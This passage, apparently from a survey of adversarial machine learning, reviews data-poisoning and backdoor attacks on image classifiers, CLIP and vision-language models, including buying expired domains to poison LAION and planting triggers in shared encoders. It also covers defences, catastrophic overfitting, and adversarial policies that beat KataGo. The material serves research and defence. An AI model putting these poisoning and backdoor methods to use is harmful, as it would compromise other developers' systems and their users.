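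An attacker can also plant a backdoor using correctly labelled images. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, and the network learns it as one more cue for that class. Four attacks of this kind, with 1% of the training set poisoned, worked on 90% to 94% of test images with the trigger. Inspecting the data by eye is a weak defence against such attacks. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned samples that had altered features and correct labels.

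Until recently, vision-language models were harder to poison in this way. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to make four open models describe people as dogs whenever a trigger was present. Earlier clean-label methods succeeded only about 5% to 15% of the time, which the team attributes to the richer content that a caption requires. Their method uses an image generator to redraw the most important part of a training picture, so that its features resemble those of a picture with the trigger while its caption still fits. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, and with 2% it still reached 60% on one model. An answer counted as a success if it contained the word "dog", so some of the older methods' successes may come from pictures that showed a dog. The backdoors also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures by 1 to 3.4 points.

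### How many poisons does an attacker need?

An attacker could plausibly poison 5% of a small collection that a developer downloads to fine-tune a model, but not 5% of hundreds of millions of images from the web. Better-designed attacks need a far smaller share. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the smallest poisoned share at which various attacks succeed more than 90% of the time: 7% for *BadNets*, 0.4% for an early clean-label backdoor, 0.05% for a later one called Narcissus, and at most 0.01% for the paper's own attack.

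Their attack exploits the region between two classes. According to their analysis, a relabelled example there shifts the weights about ten times as much as one deep inside a class. Few ordinary images lie in that region, so moving the boundary hardly affects accuracy on clean images. The attacker also optimises the trigger to push images towards that region, so some of the success probably comes from the trigger acting as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which would need no poisoned training examples.

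Models that learn from images and captions are easier targets. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP-style models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar features. To make a model misidentify one chosen image, they added copies of it to the training data with captions describing something else, such as basketball. They varied the captions so that training could change the image's features more easily than those of every caption.

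An attacker who targets one chosen image can put that image in the training set, so the model only has to memorise a few wrong captions. Three poisoned examples among 3 million images worked 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million worked 20%. A backdoor is harder to plant because it has to work on new images. Carlini and Terzis needed 300 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the data, for a 50% success rate using a patch that covered about half a percent of the picture.

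They also varied the size of the training set. To save computing time, they measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the trigger made the features of different images, which predicts the success rate. With 300 poisons, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the set contained 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75 poisons, it weakened once the set exceeded about a million images. Above some threshold, then, the number of poisons matters more than their share of the training set.

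The weighted-sum example suggests why. Each training step raises the trigger's weight by an amount roughly proportional to $p$. With $N$ images and batches of a fixed size $B$, one pass through the data takes $N/B$ steps, so the total push is proportional to

$$p\times\frac{N}{B}=\frac{\text{number of poisons}}{B}$$

Adding ordinary images lowers the share of poisoned ones but also lengthens the training, and the two effects cancel out. In a real network, ordinary images may gradually undo some of the poisoned images' effect, which could explain why 75 poisoned images were no longer enough in the largest training sets.

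Attacks on the captions show a similar pattern. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the success rate for attacks on a chosen image levelled off at 35 poisoned captions, while backdoors triggered by words or sentences needed 75 to 250. A larger, noisier dataset required more. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

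Larger models are no safer from backdoors. Carlini and Terzis never planted one in a model with 1 million weights, but they succeeded some of the time with 5 million and consistently with 30 million.

### Who can place data in a training set?

An attacker might publish a ready-made collection of training data, work as a paid labeller or run a training service for other companies. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) also lists fine-tuned models that volunteers share online, whose users never see the training data. Collections scraped from the web are the ones most people could tamper with, since anyone can put a picture online, but an attacker can't normally be sure that a particular picture will be included.

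*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for an attacker to be sure of getting malicious images into a training set. Collections such as LAION-400M are too large to distribute and raise copyright problems, so their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Whoever buys such a domain controls the images that later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

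New collections have the same weakness. One with 747 million images took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded the older lists, the team bought expired domains and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

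The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could plant errors by replacing only the images. They picked captions that already mentioned the desired class and replaced the matching images in their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 replaced images, or 0.00025% of the collection, they made a CLIP-type model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Another attack of the same size made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. The 60% is a rough figure because it comes from one trained model and ten classes.

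Text datasets have a related problem. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and an attacker can predict when each article will be copied. An edit made just before then stays in the copy permanently.

There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale collection. They looked for signs of one in a collection of 3 million captioned images by checking for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with changed images. They could have missed a careful attacker, especially one who needed only a few hundred images.

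Maintainers can guard against altered images by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted this. But hashes also reject images with harmless changes, such as pictures a website has resized. About 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed within months of its release, so a strict check would have discarded over 40% of the collection. Hashes also can't catch an image that was already poisoned when the maintainers first recorded it.

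### Filtering the training data

A developer who can't control the source of the data can try to remove poisons before training. Some filters flag examples whose labels differ from those of similar images, and others look for images that form a separate cluster within their class. In Han and colleagues' tests, such filters often discarded a lot of good data. Against gradient matching with a budget of 16 brightness steps, a filter called EPIC removed 20,174 of the 50,000 images but found only about 60 of the 500 poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 5%, so that measure alone would give a misleading picture of how well the filter separates poisons from good data.

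Defenders can also watch how quickly the model learns each example, because a simple trigger is often easier to learn than the normal task. This works poorly for models like CLIP. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that such models learn the trigger and the normal content of poisoned images together, so the loss on those images falls at about the same rate as the loss on clean data.

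Many filters compare the training data with a set of examples that the developer believes to be clean. They can fail if some of those examples are poisoned. One detector did worse than guessing when just one of its 100 supposedly clean images was poisoned.

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two known poisons. It compares every other training image $x$ with these, using features from a network trained on a different collection, and computes a weighted vote:

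$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s(x,x_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s(x,x_j)}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two images' features, $g_j$ is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much more the closest matches count. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. Each poison then counts almost 50 times as much as a clean image, and the vote is 0.83. SAGE removes every image with a vote of at least 0.5.

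In every test against the three attacks on a single image, the filter on average found at least 480 of the 500 poisons while discarding at most 2% of the training set. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. In the gradient-matching tests, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 5 points, which seems too much to be explained by losing so little data. Accuracy also fell by about 4 to 7 points with the four rival filters, so the training set-up may be partly responsible.

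SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of marked images. A filter called FLARE reduced this to between 5% and 10%, but left the model only 46% to 55% accurate.

The main obstacle to using SAGE is that it needs two known poisons to start from. Inspectors miss most clean-label poisons, so a developer may have none until an attack has caused visible harm and someone has traced it to the data. SAGE also relies on the remaining poisons resembling the known ones. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though somewhat less effective, but didn't test this.

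Pang Wei Koh and colleagues used the same approach against a spam filter. They designed poisoned examples that lay close together, so that none stood out as an anomaly. Poisoning 3% of the training data raised the filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, despite defences that stopped attacks not designed to evade them.

### Inspecting the trained model

A buyer who never sees the training data can examine only the model. One common method tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the buyer searches for a single small change that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. The buyer has to compare classes because small changes can fool clean networks too.

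*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies this idea to versions of CLIP that a developer has adapted to a new task, using unrelated images for the search. With 1,000 images, the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor an average of 95% of the time across ten tasks. With 100 images, the average was 60%, and results ranged from 1% on one task to 100% on another.

This search is easiest when the trigger is a small patch. Guo and colleagues instead used a faint pattern over the whole picture, and a reconstruction method designed for vision-language models detected only about 30% of their backdoors. They also tried pruning, which removes some of the network's units in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Removing 10% of the units made the model worse at its normal task, but the backdoor worked as well as before. The separate trigger units in the *BadNets* networks would have been a better target,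 but later attackers had good reason to avoid such an obvious structure.

### Guarantees against a few poisons

Some defences are proven to work however clever the attacker is, as long as the number of poisons is small. The developer splits the training data into many separate groups, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group by its content alone, so adding one poison affects only one group and can change only one vote.

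Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and the rest for other labels. Each poison can at most turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 90 by two. An attacker would therefore need at least 45 poisons to produce a tie. In general, if the winning label leads the runner-up by $G$ votes, the answer is safe against any number of poisons below $G/2$.

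The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 groups leaves 200 images for each model, too few to learn to recognise ten kinds of object well, and weak models seldom agree by a wide margin. A defence of this kind that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020 could guarantee the answers for half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine added poisons, while the attacks that Han and colleagues tested on the same collection used 500.

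## Which attacks depend on the particular way a system was trained?

Data poisoning works against many kinds of model, since the attacker only has to control some of the training examples. Other attacks work only because the developer made a particular choice, such as copying layers from a public model, learning from unlabelled pictures or using a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. Sometimes the attacker only needs to know about that choice, but in other cases they must control part of the training process.

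### Copying layers from a public model

Few developers have enough data to train a large image network from scratch, so many copy the layers of a public model and adapt them to their own task, which is called transfer learning. They often freeze the copied layers, so their weights never change, and train only a new final layer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, built a face recogniser for 65 people this way. With ten pictures of each person, it reached 93.47% accuracy, while a network of the same design that started from random weights did little better than guessing.

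Let $g$ be the frozen public layers and $h$ the private layers that follow, so that the whole system computes $S(x)=h(g(x))$. The private layers receive only the features $g(x)$. If an attacker alters a picture $x$ into $x'$ so that its features match those of another person's picture $x_t$, then

$$g(x')=g(x_t)\quad\Rightarrow\quad S(x')=S(x_t)$$

whatever $h$ is. The attacker finds $x'$ by matching features, as in the attacks on commercial vision-language models, but here the private system contains an exact copy of the public layers. A perfect match is seldom possible with a small change, so the attacker gets as close as the budget allows.

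Wang and colleagues attacked four systems, making 1,000 attempts on each. They set limits on the size of the changes by eye, so that people would not notice them.

| Task | Copied layers left frozen | Attacker's chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Road signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

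The attack worked less well when the developer froze fewer layers, but the tasks, networks and budgets also differed. Tests on single systems give better evidence. On the road-sign system, the attack worked best when it matched the features at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Retraining every layer does not always protect a system. In a classifier for ants and bees, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 88.0% to 87.4%, probably because the training was too short to change the weights much.

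The attacker needs the public model's weights but not the private system's weights or training data. The attacker must also know which public model the developer used, and Wang and colleagues could often identify it with a few queries. For each candidate model, they computed an image that made its last feature layer output only zeros. When a system built on that model receives the image, its final layer's scores depend only on that layer's constants, and the scores for the different labels are unusually even. This method identified the right public model for all seven systems whose developers had retrained only the final layer.

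One remedy is to retrain all the layers with a penalty that pushes their features away from the public model's. On the face recogniser, this reduced how often the attack produced a chosen label from 92.6% to 30.87%, but it also lowered accuracy from 98.55% to 95.69%. The attack still produced some wrong label 91.45% of the time, and retraining took two hours instead of a few minutes. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a review, also recommends changing the copied layers considerably.

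This defence works against an attacker who relies on one exact copy, but it probably protects less against newer attacks that match several public encoders at once.

### Compromised encoders

A public model may also be malicious. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, pointed out that many ready-made components in machine learning systems come from untrusted sources. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a pretrained encoder can affect every system built on it, even if the developers' own data and training are clean.

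Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed how this works. The attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$, a collection of unlabelled images and a reference picture $r$ of the target class, such as a truck. The attacker then trains an altered encoder $f'$ to maximise the average of

$$s\big(f'(T(x)),f'(r)\big)+s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)+s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

where $T(x)$ is an image with the trigger added and $s$ measures the similarity of two sets of features. The first term gives any image with the trigger the features of a truck. The second keeps the truck's own features where they were, so that a later classifier still recognises it. The third leaves the features of ordinary images unchanged. Without the third term, accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 76% to 50%, and the backdoor stopped working because the classifier no longer recognised the truck.

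One altered encoder could support several attacks at once. Jia and colleagues gave it a different trigger for each of three tasks and trained a separate classifier for each task. The triggers worked on 93.35% of road sign images and on every test image of house numbers and everyday objects. Accuracy on images without a trigger fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. When the team altered CLIP, the backdoor worked on at least 99.3% of images in each of the three tasks.

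The attacker doesn't need the developer's data, but must guess the task and find a reference picture that the finished classifier will label correctly. Of three truck pictures from the internet, one gave a success rate of 99.73%, while the others gave 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker who doesn't know which picture will work can simply use several. If a system is built for a task the attacker didn't foresee, it still inherits the altered features, but the attacker can't be sure what label the trigger will produce.

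Checking the finished classifier for backdoors didn't help much. A method that reconstructs triggers missed all three backdoors Jia and colleagues tested it on. A detector trained on 200 clean and 200 backdoored models did no better than guessing. The simplest protection is to download an encoder from its original publisher and check the file's cryptographic hash. This protects against altered copies republished by someone else, but not against a dishonest publisher.

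### Learning from unlabelled data

Labels are expensive, so some developers use semi-supervised learning, in which they label a few pictures and add many unlabelled ones. The model guesses a label for each unlabelled picture and then trains on its guesses. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker can steer those guesses without supplying any labels.

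Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a certain photograph of a cat as a dog. The attacker adds a series of unlabelled images to the training data, changing gradually from a labelled picture of a dog into the cat photograph. The first image is almost identical to the dog, so the model predicts "dog". After training on that prediction, it tends to give the next image the same label, and the error spreads along the series until it reaches the cat.

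The attacker needed to control only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or 50 images in a collection of 50,000. Comparable attacks that use correctly labelled images need about 1%. The attacker must know one of the labelled pictures and be able to add images to the collection. Adding images is easy if the developer gathers them from the web.

Filters that look for suspicious labels do little against this attack because the planted images are unlabeled. Carlini suggested watching how the model's guessed labels change during training. The guesses for planted images depend mostly on one another, while the guess for an ordinary image depends on many other images.

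### Training shared among many parties

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, for example on their phones. They send only their weight changes to a central server, which averages them. This protects private data, but it also lets every participant change the model's weights directly.

A dishonest participant can cancel the effect of averaging by scaling up the change it sends. With 100 participants, each one's change counts for only 1% of the total, so the attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies the resulting change by 100. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who took part in a single round could make the shared model perform the backdoor task with 100% accuracy.

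The server can limit the size of each participant's change, although an attacker who takes part in many rounds could still make progress with small changes. Inspecting individual changes is harder because some systems encrypt them so that the server can access only their sum.

### Data order, resizing and compression

An attacker can also interfere with training by changing the order of the data, without altering any picture or label. Developers normally shuffle the data and train on small batches, assuming the order is random. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that someone who controls the order can slow training, undo earlier progress or plant a backdoor. To plant one, the attacker picks batches of ordinary images whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. Gradient matching uses the same idea, but the attacker alters the images. The ordering attack requires control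 of the software that feeds data to the model, so a developer can prevent it by shuffling the data with trusted code.

Attackers with much less access can exploit image resizing. Most networks accept only one image size, so developers shrink larger pictures first. Some resizing methods use only a few of the original pixels. For example, shrinking a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 200 by 200 by keeping the nearest pixel uses one pixel in 25. An attacker who changes just those pixels can make a picture that looks like a dog at full size and a cat after shrinking. Qixue Xiao and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2019. The attacks work on finished systems, and they can also hide a poisoned image from anyone who checks the training data at full size. The attacker has to know the resizing method and the final size, but nothing about the model. In 2020, Erwin Quiring and colleagues traced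 the weakness to the skipped pixels. Developers can fix it by using a method that averages all the pixels in each block.

Developers often compress a trained model by rounding its weights to a few fixed values, which makes it smaller and faster. Weights of 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same effect in the original model, but rounding to whole numbers turns them into 0 and 1. Sanghyun Hong and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit such differences to produce a model that behaves normally until somebody compresses it. The attacker must control the original training. The compressed version may be inaccurate or contain a backdoor, so developers should test it as well as the original, although an ordinary test set won't reveal an unknown trigger. Of the remedies that Hong and colleagues tried, only retraining consistently removed the hidden behaviour.

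### Catastrophic overfitting

A developer can also accidentally create a serious weakness while trying to make a model robust. Adversarial training with a multi-step attack is slow, and an obvious shortcut is to use the one-step fast gradient sign method instead.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, compared several versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested the trained networks with a 50-step attack from ten random starts.

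| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the 50-step attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
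| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Two of the networks had no robustness against the stronger attack, despite training on attacked images throughout. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the network overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training pictures, as it would in ordinary overfitting. The same study produced a similar collapse with another one-step attack, so the problem is not limited to the fast gradient sign method.

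The collapse is sudden. In one experiment in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), it happened around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with the one-step attack would think the network had become twice as robust.

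#### How a network defeats only the one-step attack

A one-step attack relies entirely on the gradient at the original image. Training can therefore lower the loss on attacked images either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface so that this gradient points in a direction useless to the attack.

A picture with only two brightness values shows how. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two values, each limited to 8 brightness steps, and suppose the loss near the picture is

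$$L(a,b)=0.5+0.015\,a+0.005\,b-0.005\,ab$$

At the original picture, the loss rises with both $a$ and $b$, so the one-step attack raises both by 8. But the last term then subtracts 0.32, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.34. The attack has made the picture easier to recognise, raising the probability of the correct label from 61% to 71%.

A multi-step attack might begin by raising both values by 2 and then recompute the gradient. At this new point, the loss rises as $b$ gets smaller, so the attack starts lowering $b$. It ends at $a=8$ and $b=-8$, where the loss is 0.90 and the probability of the correct label is 41%. If there are only two labels, the network picks the wrong one. Training on the one-step attack would never reveal this error, because its single step doesn't reach this point.

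Real networks show the same pattern. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, reports that the one-step attack lowers the loss on a few training images, even before the collapse. In its experiments, adding a penalty on these images prevented the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how quickly the gradient changes within the budget:

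$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change within the budget. The result is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. This value fell sharply when the network collapsed. The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the loss that keeps the gradients aligned.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also explain why a random start helps. It makes the average change smaller, about 7/255 instead of 8/255, and the one-step approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Wong and colleagues had thought that it helped by making the training examples more varied. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion reduced the step to 7/255 with no randomness, they got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for a random start. Even with a random start, training collapsed completely once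 the budget reached 10/255.

#### Why training does not recover

Once the one-step attack used in training stops fooling the network, the network is in effect training on ordinary pictures, so training does little to make it robust again. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, traced this collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%.

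Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights do. This averaged network maintained 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. Pan then moved gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5% along the way, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so it gets almost no signal to move them back.

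This suggests a remedy that takes little computation. Pan tested the network with a ten-step attack after every pass through the data and reset the weights to their running average if robust accuracy fell more than 8 percentage points below its best. Pan also added loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images similar. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 50.49% of a multi-step method that takes considerably longer.

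Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved. Pan calculates that they would be consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also did not work for plain one-step training, because the running average eventually loses its robustness there too. In one run without the reset, the network kept a high score in the regular ten-step test even though it had lost its robustness to a stronger attack. Weaker tests can be even more misleading. After one collapse, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack was 86%. Developers who use fast training therefore need a much stronger attack for the final test than for training.

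In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor. They think the network learns to detect the pattern that the one-step attack adds and uses it to find the right label. One of their collapsed networks labelled 80.80% of unaltered images correctly and 76.62% after the one-step attack, but none after a multi-step attack. Further training on clean images relieved the problem only temporarily. The comparison explains why the network's resistance is so specific to one attack, but here nobody planted the pattern, and an attacker doesn't need to know it because any sufficiently strong multi-step attack will work.

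### Which of these attacks threaten current systems?

Attacks that need only public knowledge of how a system was trained probably work on more systems now than in 2018, because so many now share a few encoders. LLaVA, which uses CLIP unchanged as its first stage, is vulnerable in much the same way as the face recogniser with frozen layers. If an altered picture gives exactly the same CLIP features as a picture of a dog, LLaVA will answer any question about the two pictures identically, whichever language model follows. Commercial models with private encoders are harder targets, because the attacker has to develop the attack on a different model and rely on it transferring.

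Robots and vehicles also reuse these encoders. How much of an encoder's weakness carries over to a new system depends on how far the developer retrains the encoder, as the flower classifier showed. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes CLIP and the similar encoder SigLIP as shared components whose weaknesses spread to every system built on them. That is too strong as a general rule, but it is more accurate for systems that leave the encoder frozen.

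Recent attacks on encoders also need less information about the final task. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews two from 2025. AnyAttack needs no labels because it learns to alter one image so that it resembles another chosen at random. BadVision, which is closer to BadEncoder, alters the vision encoder so that any image with a trigger gets the features of a target picture. The language model then describes the target.

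BadVision works only if a developer adopts the altered encoder. Attacks on data order and compression also require control of some part of the training, so they threaten developers who download models or hire outside trainers more than those who train their own models with trusted code. Other attacks are easier for outsiders, who can submit a picture that changes when resized, post unlabelled images online or join a federated system that is open to the public.

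Attackers may also no longer need the original developer's data to take control of a model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two methods, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that plant backdoors in vision-language models without it. Someone could therefore download an open model, add a backdoor, and publish the result as an improved version.

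## How did weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, a method called self-play, so its opponent in every training game was trying to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether this had made KataGo robust by training a second program to beat it. The second program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it played so badly in general that a novice could beat it.

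The method grew out of work on simulated robots. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoids that had learned two-player contests through self-play. They trained adversarial policies, which learn to beat one particular opponent. These policies could often win just by causing small changes in the opponent's movements. But the humanoids performed worse than people, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill, which could not explain the losses of a superhuman program like KataGo.

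### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins.

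KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives each possible move a probability, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of visits. At each of its own turns in the tree, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

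$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value found after that move, $\pi(c)$ is its policy probability, $N$ and $N(c)$ count the visits to the current position and to the move, and $\alpha$ controls how widely the search explores. Suppose two moves have the same average value, $\alpha$ is 1 and the position has had 101 visits. A move with a probability of 50% and 50 visits gets a bonus of about 0.098, while an unvisited move with a probability of 1% gets 0.1. The search spends about 50 visits on the first move before it tries the second once. If the network wrongly gives a good move a low probability, the search may take a long time to correct the mistake.

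During self-play, the policy output learns to match the search's choice of moves, and the value output learns to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest well-tested KataGo network of 2022. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 search visits it plays better than any human.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

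The attackers had grey-box access, so they could run KataGo's network on any position. Their program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started from random weights and was small, needing about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position.

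A normal Go program searches as though its opponent would choose moves the way it does, an assumption that would be wrong against KataGo. The attacker's search instead ran KataGo's policy network at each of KataGo's turns and sampled a move from its output. This predicts how KataGo would play without search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search at each of those turns, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search. The main attack used the first version, with 600 visits per move.

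A program with random weights would lose almost every game against the final KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore started training it against an early, weak version and switched to a stronger one whenever it won more than half of its games. Once it could beat the final network, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits and raised the required win rate to 75%.

### Winning by a pass

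The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, which KataGo otherwise controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead.

The trick depended on the scoring rules. When people play, they agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules in these games left most such stones on the board, and an area that KataGo surrounded counted as its territory only if there were no enemy stones inside. Some observers suggested that KataGo was simply following human custom, but Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its features for human-style play and that its training had included these rules. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points, but it lost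 by an average of 86.

This attack took the equivalent of 20.4 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre chip, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. But it fails against even modest search, and it stopped working altogether once KataGo had 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also blocked it with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a useful move might remain, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a new weakness, because passing is the only safe choice in some positions.

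### Capturing a ring of stones

The team then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place, and this attacker found a different strategy. It first builds a small group that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo's stones spread around this group until they form a ring, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones by capturing the small group inside or some of the stones outside, but it plays elsewhere until no defence is left. The attacker then captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

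In one game the team analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring of stones with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most games the estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

This cyclic attack also worked without the passing rule, and search was a much weaker defence against it.

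| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few users could search further.

Search does help in many positions. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found its last chance to win in each. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of those positions. But the attacker learned to set traps that take more moves to complete. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the attacker captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. When the team gave KataGo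 a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move every time.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The true share may be lower, because the figure for KataGo is a minimum. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

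The attacker was still bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played over 2,300 games on the public server KGS, where it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search treated human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have hurt its play a little.

### Attacks on other programs, and by people

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. The attacker's search was also still predicting KataGo's moves, which often differed from the new opponents' moves. In separate work, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero and won 65% of games when it searched with 800 visits. That program may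 have been slightly weaker than the best humans.

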